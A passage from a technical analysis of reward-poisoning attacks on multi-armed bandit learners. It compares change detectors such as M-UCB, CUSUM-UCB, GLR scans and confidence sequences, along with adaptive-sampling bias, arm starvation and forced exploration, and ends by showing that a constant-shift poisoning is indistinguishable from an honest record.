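M-UCB's guarantee requires knowing the smallest change size in advance. Cao and colleagues say that the algorithm also runs well when their assumptions fail, and they advise choosing the smallest change that matters, since small changes cause little regret. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who lowers one arm's mean by less than $d$, because the arm that overtakes it is then less than $d$ worse. The advice is less reassuring for anyone who cares which arm wins, such as a writer whose article is displaced.

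For two arms, 10,000 rounds and a change of 0.5, the formula gives a window of 924 pulls, which is too long to detect the change in case 1. When A reaches 924 rewards, its 100 clean ones make the two sums differ by 50, but the threshold $b$ is 96. The difference then shrinks as the clean rewards leave the window.

The window is so long because the formula assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which allows for noise as large as $\sigma = 0.5$. If we know that $\sigma$ is 0.1, the window can be 25 times shorter. A window designed for changes of 0.5 then has 38 pulls and detects case 1 at the eighth tampered pull. A window designed for changes of 0.3, which is A's lead over B, has 104 pulls and takes 13 tampered pulls to detect it.

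### Cumulative sums: CUSUM-UCB

*A Change-Detection Based Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, by Liu, Lee and Shroff, adapts Page's 1954 cumulative sum test (CUSUM) to bandits. The test adds up evidence of a change and returns to zero whenever the total turns negative. Its usual form requires the reward distributions before and after the change, which a bandit learner doesn't know. The paper's algorithm, CUSUM-UCB, uses the data to estimate the mean reward before the change.

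It averages an arm's first $M$ rewards to get a baseline $\hat u_0$. From then on it keeps two totals, one for rises and one for falls:

$$g_k^+ = \max(0,\ g_{k-1}^+ + y_k - \hat u_0 - \varepsilon), \qquad g_k^- = \max(0,\ g_{k-1}^- + \hat u_0 - y_k - \varepsilon),$$

where $y_k$ is the arm's $k$-th reward. The detector raises an alarm when either total reaches a threshold $h$. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with epsilon-greedy exploration.) Subtracting $\varepsilon$ at every step makes both totals tend downward while the mean stays put. If the mean falls by more than $\varepsilon$, $g^-$ starts to climb.

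The designer must choose $M$, $\varepsilon$ and $h$. Liu and colleagues assume that every change is at least $3\varepsilon$, so this detector also requires knowing the smallest change size in advance. Their analysis covers only rewards that are 0 or 1.

For case 1, suppose the smallest change of interest is 0.3, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the baseline were exact, the probability that a total starting from zero would ever reach $h$ by chance would be at most $e^{-2\varepsilon h/\sigma^2}$. Setting $h = 0.68$ keeps the false alarm probability to 5% across 10,000 possible starting points, two totals and two arms. Each tampered reward adds 0.4 to $g^-$, so the second one takes it past $h$ and triggers the alarm.

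The baseline is an estimate, and its error affects every step. An average of 50 rewards has a standard error of 0.014. If the baseline is too high by twice that, the downward drift of $g^-$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.072 per step, and the bound on the probability that $g^-$ raises a false alarm over 10,000 pulls rises from about 1% to nearly 60%. Averaging more rewards would reduce the error, but the learner would spend more time without a working monitor.

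Liu and colleagues also describe a variant, based on the Page–Hinkley test, that replaces the fixed baseline with the running average. This average becomes more precise over time, but it also shifts toward any tampered rewards.

### A scan over every split: GLR-klUCB

In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) chose the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) as their detector because it needs no information about the arms' means or the size of the changes. For each possible split of the rewards into earlier and later ones, the GLR measures how much better two separate means explain the rewards than a single mean does. It then takes the largest improvement over all splits.

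The inputs are all of an arm's rewards since the last alarm and the permitted false alarm probability $\delta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the statistic is

$$\max_{s}\ \Big[\, s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{old}}, \hat\mu_{\text{all}}) + m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{\text{new}}, \hat\mu_{\text{all}})\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y},$$

where $\hat\mu_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the whole record. The function $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how far apart two click rates are. The detector raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold that grows slowly with the number of pulls. Besson and colleagues proved that, with a suitable threshold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm on one arm is at most $\delta$. Their simulations suggested that the proven threshold is too cautious, and they recommend $\ln(n^{3/2}/\delta)$ in practice.

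Suppose the article whose click rate falls from 5% to 2% now has 10,000 clean pulls before the drop, and we allow a 2.5% false alarm probability. Ignoring noise, the recommended threshold raises an alarm after about 1,650 tampered pulls and the proven one after about 7,000. Even the proven threshold does better than the running-average test with $\sigma = 0.5$, which cannot detect this drop with so short a clean history. The improvement comes from $\mathrm{kl}$, which accounts for the smaller spread of rare clicks.

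With normal noise of known size, the statistic for a given split is

$$\frac{s\,m}{s+m}\cdot\frac{(\hat\mu_{\text{old}} - \hat\mu_{\text{new}})^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is half the square of the gap in standard errors. Besson and colleagues cite a result by Maillard that allows a threshold of $(1 + 1/n)\ln(3n^{3/2}/\delta)$. In case 1, with $\delta = 0.025$ for each arm, the statistic at the first tampered pull is 12.4 and the threshold is 11.8, so the alarm sounds at once. Shekhar and Ramdas report that Maillard's original proof was incomplete and that his corrected bound has an additional term. A slightly higher threshold could postpone the alarm to the second tampered pull, when the statistic is 24.5.

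Knowing the noise level matters here too. The version for rewards between 0 and 1 would use only that range in case 1. With its recommended threshold, it would need 25 tampered pulls to detect the tampering, only slightly fewer than the running-average test.

Scanning every split also takes total time that grows with the square of the number of rounds, while UCB1's total time grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For 10,000 pulls of one arm, the scan checks about 50 million splits. A computer handles that easily, but a busy website may record millions of pulls. The monitor can skip some pulls and splits without weakening the false alarm guarantee. Detection may then take slightly longer, though the effect on regret was negligible in experiments by Besson and colleagues.

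### Confidence sequences that fail to meet

Shekhar and Ramdas's monitor can use any method that produces confidence sequences. It builds one forward sequence from the arm's first reward onward. After every pull, it also builds a backward sequence that starts with the newest reward and adds older ones one at a time. If the mean has changed, the forward intervals settle around the old mean and some backward intervals settle around the new one. The monitor raises an alarm when no value lies in every forward interval and every backward interval.

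The designer chooses an error level $\alpha$ for the sequences but does not need to specify a smallest change size. If each sequence fails with probability at most $\alpha$, the average run length is at least $1/(2\alpha) - 3/2$. Most constructions of a backward sequence require independent rewards, because their proofs must work in both directions of time.

In the same year, Shekhar and Ramdas removed the backward sequences in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*. Their monitor starts a new forward sequence at every pull and keeps the old ones running. It raises an alarm when no value lies in every interval of every sequence. The average run length is at least $1/\alpha$, about twice the earlier guarantee, and the rewards no longer have to be independent.

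For normal noise, Shekhar and Ramdas give an interval after $n$ rewards with radius

$$1.7\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

A suggested rough guideline is $\alpha = 0.001$, which means an average of at least 1,000 pulls of the arm between false alarms. In case 1, the sequence that began with A's first reward has a radius of 0.049 after the 100 clean pulls, and the one that begins with the first tampered reward has a radius of 0.426. Their intervals are centred on 0.8 and 0.3. The radii add up to 0.475, which is less than the 0.5 between the centres, so the intervals don't overlap and the alarm sounds at the first tampered pull.

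If one false alarm per 1,000 pulls is too many, the monitor can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$ by giving the sequence that starts at pull $n$ the smaller error level $6\alpha/(\pi^2 n^2)$. With the 5% standard from the two-arm example, the alarm in case 1 then comes at the second tampered pull.

Under that stricter standard, the delay also depends on when the change happens. Sequences that start later have smaller error levels and wider intervals, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* that no method meeting this standard can have a delay limit that holds for every possible change point, whereas methods that control only the average run length usually can. An attacker can therefore gain a small advantage by waiting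 if the monitor is designed almost never to raise a false alarm, but the table above shows that this advantage grows slowly.

This comparison of the versions for case 1 uses $\sigma = 0.1$ throughout and ignores noise. The versions have different false alarm standards, so small differences in delay mean little.

| Detector | Smallest change needed in advance? | False alarm standard | Delay in case 1 |
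|---|---|---|---|
| Half-windows, $w = 104$ | Yes, to set $w$ | Probability at most 0.0001 in 10,000 rounds | 13 |
| Cumulative sums, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Yes, to set $\varepsilon$ | Probability at most 0.05 in 10,000 rounds, if the baseline is exact | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio scan | No | Probability at most 0.05 ever | 1 |
| New sequence at each pull | No | Average run length of at least 1,000 pulls per arm | 1 |
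| New sequence at each pull, with shrinking error levels | No | Probability at most 0.05 ever | 2 |

### How long detection must take

The delays of good detectors follow a common approximation,

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D},$$

where $1/\alpha$ is the average run length and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tampered distribution from the clean one. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probability densities of clean and tampered rewards, then

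$$D = \mathbb{E}_{p_1}\left[\ln\frac{p_1(X)}{p_0(X)}\right].$$

This is how much one tampered reward $X$ raises the log odds of tampering, on average. On clean data, the probability that a single test's likelihood ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is a natural threshold for the log of the ratio. Dividing this threshold by the average gain per pull gives the number of pulls needed.

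When the noise is normal and tampering shifts the mean by $d$, the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a shift of 0.3 has a divergence of 4.5 and takes about 1.5 pulls to detect. A shift of 0.02 has a divergence of 0.02 and takes about 345 pulls. Making the shift 15 times smaller makes the delay 225 times longer. Requiring 10,000 pulls between false alarms instead of 1,000 lengthens both delays by only a third.

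The approximation assumes a known clean distribution. If the monitor has to estimate the old mean from $s$ clean pulls, the evidence from $m$ tampered ones is $D\,sm/(s+m)$, which never exceeds $D s$. With 345 clean pulls or fewer, a monitor with that threshold is not expected to detect the shift of 0.02, however long the tampering lasts. With 1,000 clean pulls, it needs about 530 tampered ones.

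For rewards between 0 and 1, *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* proves a detection delay of order $\ln(1/(\alpha D'))/D'$. Here $D'$ is the divergence of the tampered distribution from the nearest distribution whose mean lies within half the shift of the old mean. With normal noise, halving the distance between the means would divide the divergence by four. The theorem also requires a long clean history, about 9,600 pulls for a shift of 0.3 at $\alpha = 0.001$. The proof needs that many pulls to cover every distribution on the interval, but an easy case like the two-arm example needs far fewer.

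### Small shifts and slow drift

Windows limit how much evidence a monitor can collect. A persistent shift keeps adding evidence to a full record. But in a test that compares the average rewards in the older and newer halves of a window, the difference peaks when the tampered rewards fill exactly the newer half. The difference then shrinks as tampered rewards enter the older half, and the averages match again once they fill the whole window.

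With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the M-UCB threshold for 10,000 rounds, a window of ten pulls detects a shift only if it exceeds about 0.40, which is more than A's lead over B, unless noise increases the measured difference. A window of 104 pulls detects shifts above 0.12, but it needs 13 tampered pulls to detect a drop of 0.5, while a window of 38 needs eight. By the formula, guaranteeing detection of a shift of 0.02 would require a window of about 23,000 pulls, more than twice the length of the run. A designer could run several window lengths at once, with a higher threshold to limit false alarms from the extra comparisons. The likelihood ratio scan tries every split.

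A window test is worse at detecting slow drift than a sudden drop of the same total size. Suppose A's mean falls by 0.001 with every pull after the first 100. In a window of 104 pulls, the averages of the two halves then differ by only 0.052, however long the drift lasts, which is well below the 0.123 needed for an alarm. After 300 such pulls, the mean has fallen by 0.3 and A has lost its whole lead, usually without the window test raising an alarm. The Page–Hinkley variant has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its baseline falls with the rewards.

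A test that keeps the old rewards detects this drift better than short windows do. The likelihood ratio scan, with the threshold used for case 1, would raise an alarm after roughly 120 drifting pulls, when A's mean has fallen by 0.12. The running-average test would need about 240. Its long memory makes it slow to detect sudden drops but helps it here.

Karnin and Anava (2016), in *Multi-armed Bandits*, asked what can be concluded about gradual change when a test finds nothing. Their test takes a sequence of independent rewards whose means may change at every step. It either detects non-stationarity or guarantees an upper bound on how far the means have deviated. The bound depends on the total variation, the sum of all the step-by-step changes in the mean. In the drifting example, the total variation is 0.3 after 300 drifting pulls.

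When an ordinary test detects no change, we learn only that the evidence did not cross a threshold. Karnin and Anava also proved that any changes their test misses cannot have moved the means very far relative to the means' total variation. They needed this bound to prove a regret guarantee for a learner that isn't given the amount of variation in its environment. The bound is less useful for ruling out tampering, because it depends on that total variation, which the learner doesn't have and an attacker has no reason to keep small. The test also has to search over pairs of positions in the record, which takes a lot of computation when the record is long.

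### Evidence from natural change and its limits

Researchers designed these detectors for natural changes, such as readers losing interest in a story. Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on simulated rewards and on a public Yahoo! dataset, and in both it had at most half the regret of the best competing algorithm. Liu and colleagues also used synthetic and real data, and Besson and colleagues ran a large set of simulations. These experiments mainly measure how well a learner recovers from natural changes, and none measures how often a detector catches someone trying to evade it. The delays for case 1 above are calculations, not experimental results.

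The false alarm guarantees carry over to tampering because they concern rewards that nobody has altered. The detection guarantees depend on assumptions that an attacker can break. Cao and colleagues assume that changes are far enough apart for the learner to collect a full window from every arm in between, and Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption, but an attacker doesn't have to wait that long. The delay bound in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* requires the rewards after the change to be independent of those before it, but the attacker in the standard model can make the size of each alteration depend on what the monitor has already recorded.

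Theoretical guarantees can also overstate how well a detector works at realistic sample sizes. MASTER is a well-regarded method for adapting to unknown changes in a broader class of learning problems that includes bandits. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) proved that MASTER's detector never triggers in runs of practical length, so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random. Besson and colleagues found an error in the regret analysis of CUSUM-UCB, which applied Hoeffding's inequality to a random number of observations, something the inequality doesn't allow. The error undermines the regret guarantee, but the alarm rule is still usable.

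The more recent *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a separate change detector to any bandit algorithm designed for stationary rewards, without prior knowledge of how the rewards will change. A defender could add one of the tests above to an existing learner in the same way. However, all of these tests need new rewards from the arm under attack. In case 1, the learner provides them by continuing to pull A.

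## How the learner's own choices weaken the comparison

A bandit learner gives most of its pulls to the arms that look best, so an arm's past rewards determine how many new ones a monitor sees. An attacker who lowers an arm's rewards therefore also leaves the monitor with few or no new rewards from that arm.

### Why neglected arms have low averages

A bandit learner reacts to rewards as they arrive, which makes an arm's average too low on balance. When an arm starts with lucky rewards, the learner keeps pulling it, and later rewards tend to bring the average back down. When an arm starts with unlucky rewards, the learner switches to other arms, so the average tends to stay low. If the learner fixed the number of pulls in advance, the average would be too high in some runs and too low in others, with no tendency either way.

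Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work out the bias for a learner that makes only three pulls. It pulls each of two arms once, then pulls the arm with the higher reward again, or the first arm if they tie. Suppose each arm produces a click half the time. With probability 1/4, the first arm gets no click and the second does, so the learner leaves the first arm with an average of 0. Otherwise, it pulls the first arm again, which moves that arm's average halfway towards the new reward. Both arms end up with an expected average of 0.4375 instead of 0.5.

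Nie and colleagues proved that every arm's expected average at a fixed time is at or below its true mean for any learner that meets two conditions. First, for a given number of pulls, a higher average never makes the learner less likely to choose that arm. Second, when the learner passes over an arm, that arm's rewards don't affect which of the others it picks. Epsilon-greedy and common UCB rules meet both conditions. The expected average equals the true mean only if the arm's rewards have no effect on how often the learner pulls it.

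Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_i] - \mu_i = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_i, N_i)}{\mathbb{E}[N_i]}.$$

Each pull of arm $i$ has an expected reward of $\mu_i$ whenever it happens, so the arm's expected total reward over its $N_i$ pulls is $\mu_i\,\mathbb{E}[N_i]$. The total also equals the arm's average reward times its number of pulls, $\hat\mu_i N_i$, which has expectation $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_i]\,\mathbb{E}[N_i] + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_i, N_i)$. Setting the two expectations equal shows that the bias of the average, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_i] - \mu_i$, is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_i, N_i)/\mathbb{E}[N_i]$. If arms with higher averages get more pulls, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

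The bias can be large early on. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 1 and 0.75 and a noise standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds, the bias was −0.25 for epsilon-greedy and −0.29 for a UCB rule, which is as large as the gap between the arms. Over long runs it nearly disappeared for epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, which keeps returning to neglected arms. A greedy learner that never explores still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 rounds. With five arms and 100 rounds, at least three of the averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the learner, compared with about half if there were no bias.

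Fresh pulls of a neglected arm tend to look like an improvement even when nothing has changed, because the arm's old average was too low. For the same reason, a real drop in the arm's rewards looks smaller to a monitor than it is.

Shin and colleagues show that if someone stops collecting data as soon as an arm's average looks high enough, that average tends to be too high. In their simplest example, data collection stops at an arm's first click. If the true click rate is 50%, the expected average at that point is 69%. The timing of a monitor's alarm also depends on the data, so the gap between old and new averages at that moment will usually overstate the real change.

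### Testing after every pull

The t-test, the standard textbook tool for comparing two averages, assumes that both sample sizes were fixed before any data were seen. A bandit learner breaks that assumption even if the monitor runs the test only once. Suppose ten arms have the same mean and normal noise of known size. The learner pulls each arm ten times and then drops the one with the lowest average. That average is typically 1.54 standard errors too low. If the learner later pulls that arm ten more times and a monitor compares the old and new averages at the 5% level, the monitor raises a false alarm about 14% of the time.

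Running the test repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the old average is so precise that we can ignore its error, and the monitor runs a 5% test on the new rewards after each one arrives. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten rewards and 37% after a hundred. If the testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain, because the gap between the new and old averages, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

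Bounds that hold at every sample size, such as the one behind the running-average test, avoid both problems. They cover an arm's average at every point where the learner might stop pulling it, including the unlucky points that cause the bias. In the ten-arm example, with $\delta = 0.05$, the running-average test allows the average to be off by up to 4.7 standard errors after ten pulls. A typical error of 1.54 standard errors is within that limit and leaves the false alarm guarantee intact.

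The test still loses some power. If the noise is 0.1, the dropped arm's old average is about 0.05 too low. If an attacker then lowers the arm's rewards by 0.05, the new average roughly matches the old one, and the monitor detects no change until many more rewards arrive.

### Arms that stop producing rewards

In case 2, the $3\sigma$ bonus makes up for A's deficit of 0.2 only while A has had fewer than about $2.25 \ln t$ pulls. The learner has therefore pulled A about 21 times by round 10,000 and about 31 times by round one million. A test that needed 100 pulls of A would have to wait about $10^{19}$ rounds.

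Zeng and colleagues state a general version of this effect as a lemma. It applies to the same UCB rule and uses the interval radius $\beta$ from the running-average test. Let $n$ be the number of pulls that arm A has had, and let $d$ be a margin parameter. If at some point

$$\hat\mu_A \ \le\ \hat\mu_B - 2\beta(N_B) - 3\sigma d,$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner does not choose A again until at least round

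$$e^{n d^2}.$$

The exponential comes from the logarithm in A's bonus, $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, which stays below $3\sigma d$ until $t$ reaches $e^{nd^2}$. Until then A's score cannot make up the deficit. The term $2\beta(N_B)$ allows for a later fall in B's average, since two running averages of an unmanipulated arm almost never differ by more than that.

With $n = 100$ and $d = 0.3$, the learner does not pull A until about round 8,100. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and B has also had 100 pulls, the condition requires A's average to be about 0.2 below B's. Doubling $n$ to 200 moves the limit to round 66 million. Because the lemma gives the limit as a particular round, the wait depends on when the arm meets the condition. With the limit at round 8,100, an arm that meets the condition at round 200 stays idle for about 7,900 rounds, while one that first meets it at round 8,000 might be pulled again after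 100.

An attacker who can insert false records makes starvation worse, because the learner counts those records as pulls. Each false record can lower the arm's average and also shrinks the uncertainty bonus that would otherwise lead the learner to pull the arm again. Zeng and colleagues extend the argument to epsilon-greedy and to Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the estimated probability that it is the best.

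Starvation also makes detection take more rounds. After one clean pull, the running-average test needs ten tampered pulls to detect a drop of 0.5, and a learner that has begun to avoid A makes the tenth at about round 130. That delay is still tolerable because the drop is large, but detecting a smaller drop takes more pulls, and the time between pulls grows exponentially.

An arm that the learner rarely pulls produces too little evidence to conclude either that its rewards are being manipulated or that they are not. If the learner has pulled an arm only twice in the last 50,000 rounds and the monitor raises no alarm, we learn almost nothing about whether someone is tampering with that arm.

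### Correlated rewards

The tests so far also assume that an arm's rewards are independent of each other. This assumption often fails when rewards come in groups. For example, a reader who clicks on one article may be in the mood to click on several, so the rewards from one visit tend to be high or low together.

Correlation makes an average of rewards less precise than it would be if the rewards were independent. If 100 rewards each have a correlation of 0.1 with every other, the true standard error of their average is 3.3 times what the formula for independent rewards gives. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate using that formula would have a false alarm rate of about 55%. The monitor can compensate by raising its threshold, but then it takes a larger change to trigger an alarm.

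Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recover some of the lost power by weighting the rewards. They study agents (programs that make a series of decisions) whose training has finished. The agent repeats a task in episodes of $L$ steps and receives a reward at each step. Rewards within an episode can depend on each other in any way, but episodes are independent. The monitor uses a set of trusted reference episodes to estimate the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the rewards across steps.

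Suppose that the mean reward at every step falls by the same amount $\varepsilon$. A test on the plain average sees this as a shift of

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{1}}}$$

standard errors per episode, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the expression under the root is the variance of the episode's total reward. Greenberg and Mannor use the weighted sum $\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$ instead, where $X$ is the list of rewards. For this sum the shift is

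$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathbf{1}},$$

which is never smaller. They proved that if the rewards are normal, no test with the same false alarm probability has more power against a uniform drop.

The weighted sum improves on the plain average when the steps within an episode differ. Suppose an episode has two independent steps, one with noise of 1 and the other with noise of 10. The shift in the plain average is only $0.2\varepsilon$ standard deviations, because most of the average's noise comes from the second step. The weighted sum relies almost entirely on the first step, which raises the shift to $1.005\varepsilon$ and cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of about 25. If every step had the same noise and every pair of steps the same correlation, the weights would be equal and the weighted sum would do no better than the plain average.

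Greenberg and Mannor also had to account for repeated testing, and their rewards were neither independent nor normally distributed. They resampled whole episodes from the reference set, ran the monitor on these artificial sequences, and recorded the most extreme result in each. They set the threshold so that 5% of the sequences would cause an alarm. In simulated control tasks, the false alarm rates were close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

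The weighted tests did much better than the usual ones in most of these tasks. When the researchers increased the penalty on the agent's movements, the weighted tests detected the deterioration in all 100 runs, usually within a few episodes. In a task where the agent balances a pendulum, the plain average missed the deterioration even when the penalty had tripled. In another task, the plain average sometimes did better with 100 steps of data than with ten episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps were so noisy. The weighted test for a uniform drop did badly when the pendulum was lengthened, because the total reward fell while the rewards with the largest weights rose slightly. Running several tests side by side gave reasonable results in every case.

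The main conditions of this work don't hold for a bandit learner under attack. The agent in the experiments never changed its behaviour, so the starvation and bias described above could not occur. The monitor also had thousands of episodes known to be clean, though 300 were enough for reasonable results in one task. All the changes were to the simulated environment, and nobody tampered with the rewards.

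### Forced exploration

The direct remedy for starvation is to pull every arm on a schedule, whatever its average. If a learner with $K$ arms reserves a share $p$ of its rounds for this and takes the arms in turn, then $m$ new pulls of every arm take

$$\frac{K m}{p}$$

rounds. With ten arms and 1% of rounds forced, ten new pulls of each arm take 10,000 rounds.

Most forced pulls go to inferior arms, so they add regret. Suppose nine of the ten arms are worse than the best by 0.3, with noise of 0.1. In 100,000 rounds, forcing 1% of the pulls adds $1{,}000 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 270$ to the regret, while the UCB rule's own exploration would add about 31. After a million rounds the figures are 2,700 and 37. The regret from forced pulls grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with a constant $\varepsilon$ in epsilon-greedy.

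A designer can do better by choosing the share $p$ of forced pulls to suit the length of the run. Suppose the arms change once in a run of $T$ rounds with $K$ arms, the monitor needs $m$ new pulls to detect the change, and an undetected change loses about as much reward per round as a forced pull. The learner then loses $pT$ rounds to forcing and up to $Km/p$ rounds to the delay. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = \sqrt{Km/T}$. It is then $2\sqrt{KmT}$. For ten arms, ten pulls and 10,000 rounds, the best share is 10%, which loses 1,000 rounds to forcing and up to 1,000 to the delay. A 1% share is best for a run of a million rounds, but in a run of 10,000 the monitor would need the whole run to collect its ten pulls.

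Forced exploration also increases the total amount by which the attacker must alter rewards. In case 2 the alterations total about 13 over 100,000 rounds, because the learner rarely pulls A. If the learner forces 1% of its rounds and divides them equally between A and B, it pulls A 500 times and the total rises to 250. With forced exploration, the total grows in proportion to $T$. If the attacker left the forced pulls unaltered, A's average would recover, and a monitor could detect that change.

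### Detection-augmented learning

Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, developed the DAL method further. The method combines a learner, a change detector and a schedule of forced pulls. After each restart, it pulls every arm on a list once, lets the learner choose arms for a long stretch, and then repeats the cycle. The detector examines the rewards from the forced pulls. When it raises an alarm, the method discards everything the learner has learned and restarts.

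The list of forced actions must include every arm if the arms are unrelated, but it can sometimes be shorter if their rewards are related. For example, if an action's mean reward is a linear function of $q$ known features, forcing $q$ well-chosen actions is enough, because any change in the reward function alters the mean of at least one of them.

The main result is a bound on regret over $T$ rounds with $c$ changes. Let $R(T)$ bound the learner's regret when nothing changes, and let $\Delta_{\max}$ be the largest gap between mean rewards. For $K$ ordinary arms the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

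$$(c+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{c+1}\right) + \Delta_{\max}\sqrt{K (c+1)\, T}.$$

The first term is what the learner would lose if somebody restarted it at each change. The second is the loss from forced pulls and detection delays, and it grows with the square root of $T$ for the reason given above.

The guarantee depends on conditions the designer cannot check. Each change must shift the mean of some arm on the list by a detectable amount. The changes must also be far enough apart for the forced schedule to collect enough rewards before and after each one. Rewards must be independent from round to round, with a known limit on the noise. An attacker can violate the first two conditions by altering rewards only slightly or starting early.

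The schedule in the theorem also forces very few pulls. After the first restart phase begins, one cycle through $K$ arms takes

$$2\ln^2 T\,\sqrt{K T}$$

rounds. For ten arms and 50,000 rounds that is about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run. Unless an alarm restarts the schedule, the method would force each arm once at the start and never again. The cycle fits into the run only when $T$ exceeds roughly 1.7 million, and ten forced pulls of every arm would take a run of about 700 million rounds. The theorem describes how regret grows in the very long run and is no guide to how quickly a system of ordinary size would notice a change.

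Most of the experiments lasted 50,000 rounds and used this schedule, but in problems with finitely many actions Gerogiannis and colleagues also gave the detector the rewards from the learner's own pulls. They say that this leaves the theoretical properties unchanged. The false alarm bound should still hold, because it covers every point where an arm's record might stop. But the regret proof treats the learner's rounds as a fresh stationary run on the grounds that the learner's rewards play no part in deciding when to restart, and here they do play a part. The paper lists guarantees for this kind of monitoring as future work.

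Across nine types of simulated bandit problem, with about 9, 76 or 660 expected changes per run, DAL had lower regret than the competing methods. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. On nine real datasets, including news clicks, advertisements and share prices, it came first or close to first. The simulations didn't enforce the minimum distance between changes that DAL's theorem assumes, so the method seems to work even when that condition isn't met. The learner's own pulls probably explain much of this performance, as they provide many samples from good arms and few from the arms it avoids.

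One experiment does isolate forced pulls, because its detectors used only those pulls. Its delays imply that it forced pulls far more often than the theorem's schedule does. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared two rules for choosing actions. The first takes the listed actions in turn, and the second favours actions whose rewards already show some evidence of change, while still sampling every action regularly.

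| Rounds | Forced pulls | Changes detected | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | In turn | 5.1 of 9.3 | 1,624 |
| 50,000 | Favouring evidence of change | 6.3 of 9.3 | 1,030 |
| 1,000,000 | In turn | 13.1 of 15.7 | 7,482 |
| 1,000,000 | Favouring evidence of change | 13.9 of 15.7 | 3,288 |

The delays cover only the changes that the detector found. In the shorter runs, even the better rule missed about a third of all changes, and its regret was no lower than that of taking turns. In the longer runs, it reduced regret by 13%.

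None of these changes came from an attacker. Forced pulls guarantee new rewards from every arm, but the attacker can alter those rewards too unless the learner can verify them. In case 2, forced pulls of A would return rewards averaging 0.3, as all the earlier ones did.

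## Why stationary-looking poisoning escapes these tests

If arm A really had a mean of 0.3, the learner would collect the same rewards without any interference. The tests above compare an arm's older rewards with its newer ones, and a constant reduction from the first pull creates no disagreement between them. In case 2, no test on the rewards can do better than raising alarms at random without looking at the rewards.

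### Two worlds with the same record

In the tampered world, A's true mean is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward. In the honest world, A's true mean is 0.3 and the rewards are unaltered. B has a mean of 0.5 in both worlds, and the noise is always normal with $\sigma = 0.1$. Subtracting a constant from a normal reward changes its mean but not its standard deviation, so in both worlds each pull of A gives the learner an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1.

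Write $h_t$ for the record of arms and rewards up to round $t$. The probability density of a complete record is

$$p(h_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(I_t \mid h_{t-1})\, f_{I_t}(r_t),$$

where $\pi(I_t \mid h_{t-1})$ is the probability that the learner picks arm $I_t$ after the record so far, and $f_i$ is the density of the rewards it observes from arm $i$. The learner follows the same rule in both worlds, so the first factor is the same. The observed rewards have the same densities too, so every possible record is exactly as likely in one world as in the other.

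However complicated a monitor is, it amounts to a set $\mathcal{A}$ of records on which it raises an alarm. (If it also uses random numbers, they behave alike in both worlds.) Therefore

$$P_{\text{tampered}}(\mathcal{A}) = P_{\text{honest}}(\mathcal{A}) \le \delta.$$

The left side is the monitor's power in case 2, and the middle is its false alarm rate. A monitor whose false alarm rate is capped at 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting case 2. The running-average test's chance is nearer 0.5%, because its actual false alarm rate is that low.

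The argument holds however long the run lasts and however often the learner pulls A. Forced exploration only yields more draws from the same false distribution. Starting with a suspicion doesn't help either. Someone who initially gave the tampered world a 1% chance of being the true one should still give it 1% after a million rounds, because the record is equally likely in either world.

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever an arm's average reward is 0.3 or lower. This rule would detect case 2 every time, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever an unmanipulated arm's average was that low. It makes sense only for someone who already knows, from a source other than the rewards, that unmanipulated arms never have averages that low.

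Choosing B is correct in the honest world, but in the tampered one the learner loses 0.3 per round by choosing it, or nearly 3,000 over 10,000 rounds. The learner's own estimate of its regret is small in both worlds.

### Missing clicks

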